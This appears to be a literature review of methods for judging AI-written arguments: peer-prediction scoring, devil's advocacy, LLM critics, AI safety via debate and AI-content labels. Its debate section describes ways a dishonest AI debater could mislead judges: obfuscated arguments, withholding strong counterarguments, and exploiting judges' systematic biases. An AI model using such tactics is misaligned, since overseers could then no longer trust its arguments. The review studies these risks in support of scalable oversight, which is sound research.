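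A program could mark the answers to all these questions, so the philosophy questions were more like an exam than open research. The set-up also favoured honesty, because three of the four copies of the model that supplied the answers were honest, and honest answers tend to resemble each other. The researchers' theorems cover a model that deceives alone, and the researchers leave collusion between models as an unsolved problem.

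*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies similar scoring to groups of models, assuming that models run separately make independent errors given the correct answer. This seems doubtful because models that learned from much the same text are likely to share mistakes and notice the same superficial cues, even if they never communicate. Suppose most of them accept the same flawed argument and one rejects it. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so the dissenter's answer might still help the expert predict the rest. If it doesn't, the dissenter gets the lowest score, and training teaches it to accept the flawed argument too.

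## Assigned critics in organisations: devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

A payment scheme cannot reward anyone for reporting a flaw if every reader has accepted the argument, and discussion has the same weakness when everyone agrees from the start. An old remedy in organisations is to appoint somebody to disagree. For centuries, a Catholic Church official known informally as the devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood. Since the 1960s, management researchers have tested versions of this idea on business plans, which, like many conceptual arguments, rarely have a right answer that anyone can demonstrate.

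### Attacking a plan or building a rival

In devil's advocacy, one person or team writes a plan and an appointed critic checks it for inconsistencies, mistakes and irrelevant material. According to *Dialectical Approach*, the critic then writes a report or confronts the planner in front of the decision-makers. The decision-makers can accept the plan, change it or start again. The critic doesn't have to suggest anything better.

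Dialectical inquiry requires a second plan. Suppose a furniture company wants to build another factory because it expects demand to grow and wood to stay cheap. One group writes the plan and lists these assumptions. A second group assumes the opposite, that demand will stall and wood will become expensive, and writes a plan for that case, such as renting a workshop for a year. The two groups then argue until they agree on which assumptions to keep, or a senior manager and other reviewers decide, and the final plan is based on those assumptions. A devil's advocate would only warn the company that demand might stall. The procedure resembles a debate between two AIs before a judge, except that the AI debaters never have to agree.

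Experimenters usually compare both procedures with consensus, in which members talk freely and look for a plan everyone can accept. Some studies instead use an "expert approach", in which staff experts recommend one plan and nobody challenges it. The expert approach is easier to outperform, because members of a consensus group can at least disagree with each other.

### From Mason to the experiments

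*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) traces dialectical inquiry to the philosopher Hegel, who was associated with the idea that thought advances through conflict between a thesis and its antithesis. The systems theorist C. West Churchman adapted this idea in the 1960s, and in 1969 Richard Mason turned Churchman's version into a planning method. Mason wanted to expose the assumptions behind a plan, because managers who approve the plan may not notice that they are also approving its assumptions.

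In the best-known experiment, from 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had small groups of MBA students analyse a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. Judges rated the groups' assumptions and recommendations. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better ratings than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the highest-rated assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again, and more accepting of their group's decisions.

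Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same among rising middle managers. Conflict improved their decisions but reduced their acceptance of them, and devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry worked about equally well. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) reports a similar tension in real top management teams. Reduced acceptance is a serious problem in a company because the people who lost the argument often have to carry out the plan. It matters less for a panel that only has to judge an AI's argument, though reviewers who dislike the procedure may stop taking it seriously.

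Conflict seems to help because it leads groups to make more use of their members' abilities. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members could do individually, on average. Groups that used either form of conflict did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups didn't. Ordinary discussion was enough in the four-card puzzle, where one member can prove the answer to the rest. A business case has no such proof, so a good objection may be lost unless the procedure assigns someone to press it.

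These results all depend on the judges, who may simply have preferred plans that mentioned more risks. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, replaced the case and the judges with a computer game in which 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers each ran a company. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research than the others, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term planning, though investing more isn't always wise. Members liked the conflict methods better than consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result. Dialectical inquiry also outperformed consensus in Simko's own experiments with the game.

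Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer, whereas in 1986 dialectical inquiry had produced the better assumptions. Charles Schwenk tried to settle the dispute by pooling the earlier experiments in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) and a second meta-analysis in 1990. The second found that devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent.

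In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's. Those done inside organisations favoured dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. He points out that the organisations had leaders and the experimental groups didn't, which might explain the difference. The experiments are probably better evidence of whether the methods work, since a case study can't show how well the same company would have planned without them.

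Like the puzzle experiments, these studies asked groups to produce a good answer, not to tell good answers from bad ones. A devil's advocate attacks every plan, so a group with one might reject more good plans as well as more bad ones.

### Pretended and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks that an appointed critic is a poor substitute for somebody who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her account of one experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from the rest of the group but that the researchers had written in advance. After the first ballot, the participant learned that two others shared their preference for a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this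 dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate, but the dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed further support for their original view instead of thinking more widely. This suggests that an appointed critic can make the majority more committed to its view.

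In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether devil's advocates fail because nobody knows what they really believe. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. They told some participants that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, told others that the advocate privately disagreed with it, and told the rest nothing about the advocate's views. They then counted the solutions that participants proposed and rated their quality. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates, even the one said to believe the assigned position, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the critic's effect.

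Nemeth's explanation, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), is that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. She also stresses that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one real challenger frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

Sincere objections also deserve more weight because they are statistical evidence of a flaw. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed, and that 35% of readers object to a flawed argument and 10% to a sound one. If a randomly chosen reader sincerely objects, the chance that the argument is flawed rises from 50% to 78%. If an appointed critic objects, it stays at 50%, because the critic would have objected anyway, and the group can learn only from what the critic says. Participants who discounted a devil's advocate were therefore partly reasonable,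 although they had the same arguments to consider either way.

Defenders of the role reply that most critics play it badly. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* recommends practice and coaching to develop critics who ask thoughtful questions and help to develop several strong options. That may be right, but Nemeth's dissenters and devil's advocates used identical arguments, so better arguments alone wouldn't remove the difference she found.

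A better reply is that a unanimous group has no sincere dissenter to call on, so it must choose between an appointed critic and no critic, and the evidence favours the critic. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude from earlier research that both procedures improve on the expert approach. This is consistent with Nemeth's finding that sincere dissent is even better. Simko's experiments also suggest that people can argue usefully for a position they didn't choose. In a variant he called dialectical exchange, each subgroup argued for the other's plan. These groups performed about as well as those using ordinary dialectical inquiry, with noticeably less conflict.

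An appointed critic can also help without changing anyone's opinion. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes how teams often fail to share facts that only one member knows, and a critic who keeps asking questions may bring those facts out. But if every reader lacks the concept needed to see a flaw, the appointed critic probably lacks it too. A group that has a sincere dissenter may only need to find them, for example by collecting verdicts before anyone speaks and asking the minority to go first.

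### A language model as the critic

Human devil's advocates risk annoying their colleagues, and *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that they often struggle to argue for things they don't believe. A language model has no working relationships to damage and can argue for almost anything. But it is always an appointed critic, because it objects on someone's instructions.

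In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an LLM devil's advocate on 350 people in 120 groups, usually of three. The groups read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw the prediction of an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case and made a final prediction. The majority's prediction became the group's decision. The researchers had trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with relatively few earlier crimes, so it was less accurate for them. It was right on about 56% of the cases the groups discussed, compared with 75% of the practice cases.

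Some groups had no critic. The others had one of four AI critics, all run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Each critic challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and either posted three short objections at the start or joined in throughout.

Only the critic that attacked RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, very roughly six or seven percentage points, or half a case out of eight. It was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers had compared four critics with the control groups on three measures, so one result like this could easily be due to chance.

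The gain also didn't clearly come from catching the AI's mistakes. None of the four critics significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The improvement was unreliable for the Black defendants whom RiskComp handled badly, where a critic was most needed. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the critic might have done better there if it had been given information about RiskComp's training data. It received only the defendant's profile, the prediction and the discussion so far, so its objections were often general. Sometimes it repeated itself until people stopped paying attention.

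The groups with the most accurate predictions had the lowest opinion of their own performance. They rated the usefulness of what their teammates told them at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. Schweiger and his colleagues had also found better work but less satisfied members, which suggests that reviewers' own opinions are a poor measure of whether a critic helped them.

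A critic can also put people off good advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), people made decisions individually with an AI that recommended an answer, offered analysis, or played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more of the AI's good advice, both when the AI was accurate and when it wasn't. This looks like a criterion shift. Offering analysis did better when the AI was inaccurate, reducing both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people reasons to doubt an AI's answer only when they trust it highly, in the hope of reducing over-reliance without an equal rise in the rejection of good advice.

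Newer models will make better critics than GPT-3.5, but they may also be better at talking people out of sound arguments. AI systems can now out-persuade champion debaters, so a critic told to attack everything might do more harm than the one Chiang and colleagues tested.

Later experiments have mostly studied how a critic affects people who are afraid to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member who disagreed with more senior colleagues said the AI critic made them feel less alone, but another saw little point in it if the outcome would be the same. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) put a contrarian AI into student groups without revealing what it was, and students wrote about as many messages as they did without it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), however, one dissenting AI in a panel of AI advisers eased the pressure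 to conform.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The juniors believed that the seniors would decide the juniors' bonuses. The groups chose a team leader to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the risky one, and neither was right. In some discussions, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied with these discussions, but across the whole experiment about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference.

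In another version, juniors could send their objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors didn't know that any of the AI's objections came from a colleague. If Nemeth is right, this arrangement loses the benefit of sincere dissent, because it makes the juniors' objections look role-played.

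## Human judges who hear two AIs argue opposite sides

A devil's advocate who attacks every answer may put people off good answers as well as bad ones. Debate is meant to avoid this by giving each answer its own advocate. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed the method in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. They reasoned that a lie should be harder to defend than to refute, because a debater with a false answer has to keep the whole story consistent under attack, while the opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge. If the two are equally capable, the honest one should usually win, so AI systems trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

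A debate judge has to pick one side even if she distrusts both, so becoming more suspicious of both can't raise her score. The share of debates she gets right is therefore a fairly direct measure of how well she tells sound arguments from flawed ones.

### What debate needs in order to work

Debate would be most useful for arguments too long for the judge to check. Suppose one AI presents an argument with 1,024 steps and another AI says it contains a mistake. The second AI names the half that contains the mistake, then the quarter, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single step, and the judge only has to rule on that step.

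In theory, debate could let a judge with modest computing power settle questions whose full proofs would be exponentially longer than anything the judge could read (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and face cross-examination. Nobody knows whether it also holds for real debaters, whose computing power is limited.

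For debate to make a real system honest, the debaters have to argue close to their best. An AI might hold back a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn about it, and training would then never reward that argument. Buhl and colleagues have early ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. The judge also has to be right often enough about the small questions at the end of a debate. Random mistakes do limited damage, but a dishonest debater could learn to exploit mistakes that judges make consistently.

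Someone must also be able to find the flaw. Experiments with human debaters in 2020 turned up "obfuscated arguments", which contain a mistake that neither debater can locate in a reasonable time. Under the usual rules, a debater who can't point to the mistake loses, so a dishonest debater can win with a false argument by making its mistake hard enough to find.

Philosophical arguments can cause similar trouble even when no one is being dishonest. Suppose an argument depends on 20 independent premises, each 95% likely to be true. An opponent can't show that any one of them is false, yet the chance that all 20 are true is only about 36%. Buhl and colleagues favour a newer design, prover-estimator debate, in which one AI breaks its case into smaller claims and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to find the flaw. This looks better suited to the example, but it only works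 when small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. If each premise were 98% likely, the chance that all 20 are true would be about 67%, and a reader inclined to reject the argument might accept it.

Buhl and colleagues intend their scheme for AI research, including its conceptual questions. They exclude questions that involve value judgements and limit the scheme to subjects on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. They don't think their argument is strong enough yet to show that any real system is safe.

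### Debaters who have read a text the judge can't see

Several teams have tested debate by having people answer questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues let people skim a text under a time limit and gave them arguments for two competing answers, one of them wrong. People were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, even when each side could reply to the other.

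In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, widened the gap in knowledge between debaters and judges by never showing the judges the text. According to *Arguing for the truth*, a later study of AI debate, the judges relied entirely on the debaters' arguments and the excerpts the debaters chose to reveal. Most of these debaters were people, not AIs. The judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy. Consultancy was a strong comparison because the judges could question the consultant until they were satisfied, though doing so slightly lowered their score.

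*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes a similar test with AI debaters. Judges spent more than a thousand hours on it. The table gives the results for the most persuasive debaters.

| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, even though a persuasive liar might seem harder to catch. A more persuasive debater argues better for either side, but the honest debater can also quote the text to support its case.

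Training might not preserve this advantage. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained debaters on mathematics by rewarding them for persuading a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned tricks that worked on the judge. Human judges can be swayed too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. Style alone moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

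In the experiments with a hidden text, the judges lacked evidence and the debaters supplied it. Some of the gain may come simply from hearing two debaters who have read the text and who, because they argue for different answers, together reveal most of what matters. The advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. Kenton and colleagues found much the same with AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges could see everything the debaters could. Debate still beat consultancy with an assigned answer, but it didn't consistently beat the judges' unaided answers.

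An AI-written argument in philosophy is more like the mathematics than the stories, because the reader can see the whole argument. The debaters may still know more than the reader. Carro and colleagues didn't hide any text from their judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the AI debaters probably knew far more about the scientific topics. It is harder to guess how much a debater's extra knowledge matters in a dispute about, say, personal identity.

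### Claims that divide people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who start with firm opinions. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges had to say whether claims were true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

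Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then either heard two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant assigned to argue one side. The AIs could cite scientific sources, and the judges could ask them questions. Afterwards the judges answered again. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges and method | Right before | Right after | Changed their answer | Average move towards the truth |
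|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 24.1% | +15.3 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 38.3% | −12.6 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 28.2% | +14.6 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 34.8% | +6.9 |

The last column combines judges' answers with their confidence. A judge gets a positive score for becoming surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one.

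Both groups were about seven percentage points more accurate after debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the smaller lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The leads differed because consultancy affected the two groups differently, not because debate worked better on people with mainstream views. The difference in consultancy's effect wasn't statistically significant either.

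Mainstream judges gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions with either method. So for this group, debate's advantage came entirely from judges keeping the right answers they already had. Sceptics changed their minds in similar patterns under both methods.

The pattern is the same when judges are grouped by how sure they were at the start. Among judges who were at least 70% sure of a right answer, 13.1% abandoned it after a debate and 26.7% after consultancy. Among those equally sure of a wrong answer, 33.3% corrected it after a debate and 41.9% after consultancy, a difference that may well be due to chance. Debate made confident judges less likely to be talked out of a right answer, but there is no sign that it corrected confident mistakes better than consultancy did.

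The consultancy results also show how easily people believe a single fluent AI. From the published figures, judges agreed with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a d' of about 0.7. The rates were 86% and 71% for mainstream judges, and 82% and 53% for sceptics. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and a wrong consultant argued against it, they kept their answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official science also distrust chatbots, which would have helped the sceptics here, though Rahman and colleagues didn't test this.

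Judges also had a better idea of when they were right after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always claiming to be 50% sure would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancies and only slightly better after debates. Mainstream judges who stuck to a wrong answer became 10 points more confident in it after a debate and 20 points more confident after a consultancy. Sceptics who stuck to a right answer became 17 points more confident after a debate and 10 points more confident after a consultancy. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

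This is a weaker test of bias than it appears. The sceptics started out only about three points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their general attitude to COVID-19 had little effect on whether they knew the answers to narrow questions about it. The debaters could also cite sources, so they again had information that the judges lacked. GPT-4o is well behind current models, which may be more dangerous as lone consultants and more useful as debaters.

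The first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people only on COVID-19. The published version adds human judges on climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

### Questions without a scientific answer

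Scientists can find out which claims about masks or global warming are true, however controversial the topics are, so Rahman and colleagues could say when a judge had moved towards the truth. Nobody can score judges this way on whether it's wrong to eat animals, or whether a perfect copy of you would be you.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI models debated 145 scenarios that called for subjective judgement, before an AI judge told to be objective. The researchers recorded which position each model preferred, and found that models were more persuasive when arguing for it. When the debaters spoke in turn instead of at the same time, the judge tended to favour the second speaker.

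A model's preferred position might be easier to defend because it's better, or because the model learned more and better arguments for it from its training text. Researchers can tell these explanations apart on factual questions by looking up the answer, but they can't do this on ethical questions. Winning a debate about ethics therefore doesn't show that the winning side is right. If the two debaters are copies of one model, the one arguing against the model's opinion may be at a disadvantage in every debate.

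Researchers could still take an argument that philosophers consider sound, break one of its steps, and test whether a debate about it helps readers notice the flaw. This would measure the skill that matters to someone reading AI arguments, and nobody would need to know whether the conclusion is true.

### A critic who is better than the judge

In the experiments above, the researchers mostly told each AI which side to take, so the judge learned nothing from the mere fact that an AI objected to an answer. The same is true when a group appoints a devil's advocate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this problem. One AI, the proposer, answers a question and defends its answer. Another, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree, so the fact that it objects is evidence against the answer, as it is when a person sincerely dissents.

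All the judges in this work were AI models, each weaker than the model it judged. They decided whether the proposer's answer was right after either a debate or open consultancy, which has no critic. Some tasks were programming problems, and the others were puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program could check every answer. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves nearly everything scores badly.

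| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
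| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges. For those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism instead of testing it. (The last two columns cover cases where the judge's verdict was correct.) The debater was the stronger model in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

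In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers give an example. In one programming problem, the proposer had to write a program that built a tree, a diagram of branching points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. Its program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three points has a total of at least five, so the program was wrong to accept a total of three for such a tree. The judge checked the sum and changed its verdict.

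In another problem, the proposer's program failed when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected this correct objection with high confidence, without looking at the program. It replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not have.

The gain in the three successful pairs looks like better discrimination, because judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. After readers questioned the scoring, *When does debate help a weak judge* repeated the analysis with Youden's J (the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts) and still concluded that the gain was real. The paper also found a criterion shift caused by its original instructions, which encouraged the judge to be sceptical and made it reject many more right answers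 but hardly any more wrong ones. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later replies, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. This counts somewhat against the idea that lies become harder to defend under sustained attack, although the debaters hadn't been trained to use the later rounds. A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds that judges who read the proposer's full defence wrongly agreed with the proposer far more often than judges who saw only its answer. For somebody reading AI arguments, one independent objection may be more useful than several more pages from the original author.

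The rule about better critics is a promising guess, since it rests on only five pairs of models. It's also unclear whether it holds for people, who may be better than a small model at noticing that a program has no special case for zero, but worse at checking a hundred programs in a row. Elasky and colleagues do cite earlier research in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws.

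The rule is harder to use on conceptual questions. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a sample of already marked answers to see whether the critic is better, but philosophers would struggle to agree on such a sample. They could still ask whether an objection gives the reader something to check. Suppose the claim is that knowledge is true belief held for good reason. A critic who describes a woman reading the right time from a stopped clock gives readers a case they can think through themselves, while one who says the definition is too simple leaves them to take the critic's word for it.

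Nearly all of these experiments also guaranteed that one of the two answers was right. Elasky and Nakasako removed that guarantee in separate experiments, where two AIs each proposed an answer and both could be wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in most of the 16 conditions they tried. Hearing two separate consultants changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge had given before it read any arguments. Hearing a debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Each debater answered the other's objections confidently, and the judge seemed to conclude that one of them must be right.

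On open conceptual questions, both sides are often wrong, sometimes because they share a confused way of putting the question. Judges would then need the option to reject both answers. But they could also use that option to reject correct answers, so researchers would again have to check whether debate makes people more accurate or just more suspicious.

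## Telling readers that an argument was written by AI

Adding a one-sentence label is simpler than running a debate, which needs a second AI and a patient judge. The European Union and China have passed laws requiring labels on AI-generated content. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes two similar US bills from 2023 that Congress didn't pass. One hope behind labels is that people will read a text more carefully and catch more of its mistakes if they know a machine wrote it.

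If a reviewer reads only AI-written arguments, the sound and flawed ones all have the same label, so the label can help only by changing how the reviewer reads. But readers might use it as a shortcut instead. Some people trust a machine less than a person who gives the same answer, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion, and they might rate every labelled argument lower without reading any of them more closely. Others see machines as objective and expert, and might rate every labelled argument higher.

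This invented example shows how each reaction would affect a reader who, without a label, accepts 80 of 100 sound arguments and 40 of 100 flawed ones.

| Reaction to the label | Sound accepted (of 100) | Flawed accepted (of 100) | d' | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | 140 |
| Reads more carefully | 80 | 25 | 1.52 | 155 |
| Marks everything down | 70 | 28 | 1.11 | 142 |
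| Marks everything up | 90 | 57 | 1.11 | 133 |
| Trusts sound arguments less and flawed ones more | 70 | 55 | 0.40 | 115 |

Rating every argument lower or higher is a criterion shift, so it hardly changes d', and whether it improves accuracy depends on how many of the arguments are flawed. The reaction in the last row is the worst because the reader makes more mistakes on both flawed and sound arguments, which lowers accuracy whatever the mix.

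### A label that people believed and ignored

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans one of four messages written by GPT-4o, each supporting a different little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, others read that a policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label.

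The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, but it made no clear difference to how much their support changed. The change differed by 0.11 points between people who saw an AI label and people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support rose 1.04 points less with an AI label than with a human one, which could easily be due to chance. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Only among older participants did the label seem to matter, with support rising about three points less when it named an AI than when it named a human.

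This is good evidence that labelling an argument as AI-written doesn't make it much less persuasive, at least when the label calls the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust. It is much weaker evidence about whether the label makes people read more carefully. Every message argued in favour of its policy, none was deliberately flawed, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand, so a more careful reader would have found little to object to. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and people's opinions of AI may have changed since then.

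### True posts down, false posts up

An experiment with false claims gave a more worrying result. For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked 433 people in China in spring 2024 to rate the credibility of eight health posts from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written the posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site similar to X. Four gave correct information and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly added a red notice to the top of some posts, warning that an AI had generated the text.

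The label lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones, the opposite of what Lin and Zhang expected. True posts scored 0.209 points lower on a five-point scale with the label than without it. The coefficient reported for false posts, 0.922, probably measures how much the label's effect on them differed from its effect on true posts. If so, the label raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points and narrowed the gap between true and false posts by about 0.9 points. The last row of the table shows this pattern.

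Their explanation is that people see machines as objective, which helps a false post that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a true post that has to explain something. They didn't test this, and the way they chose the posts may explain the result instead. They used true posts that a test group found credible and false posts that the group doubted, so ratings of the true posts had more room to fall and ratings of the false posts had more room to rise. A label that only made people less sure of their judgement could have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle.

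Distrust of AI didn't protect people much. The label lowered the credibility of true posts more for participants with more negative attitudes to AI. On posts about food, it still raised their trust in false claims, though less than it did for other participants. This evidence is limited, because the study used only eight short posts, and Lin and Zhang say that nobody had reported this reversal before.

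### A discount for everything

Most other experiments have found that an AI label either leads readers to discount an argument or has no effect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. People who saw the note rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much.

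The note came after the article, when most people had presumably finished reading, so it can hardly have made them read more carefully. This suggests that they simply rated the article lower because of the note. Wang and colleagues also gave some people an article listing only the policy's benefits and others one that included its costs. If the note had encouraged scrutiny, it should have lowered ratings of the one-sided article more, but its effects on the two articles did not differ significantly.

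Telling readers that an argument was written by AI can also make good arguments less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants debated with a chatbot about a health conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by 13.76 points more than a control group's if they thought they were talking to a person, but by only about 7.9 points more if they knew it was an AI. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. Strong arguments partly offset this effect, so people who saw the label were still paying some attention to what the text said.

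The discount does not always appear. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a pooled analysis of 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 participants, in which AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour.

### Labels on good and bad reasoning

The experiment closest to this question is in *Label Over Logic?* by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), who asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no label. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with help from an AI.

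| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
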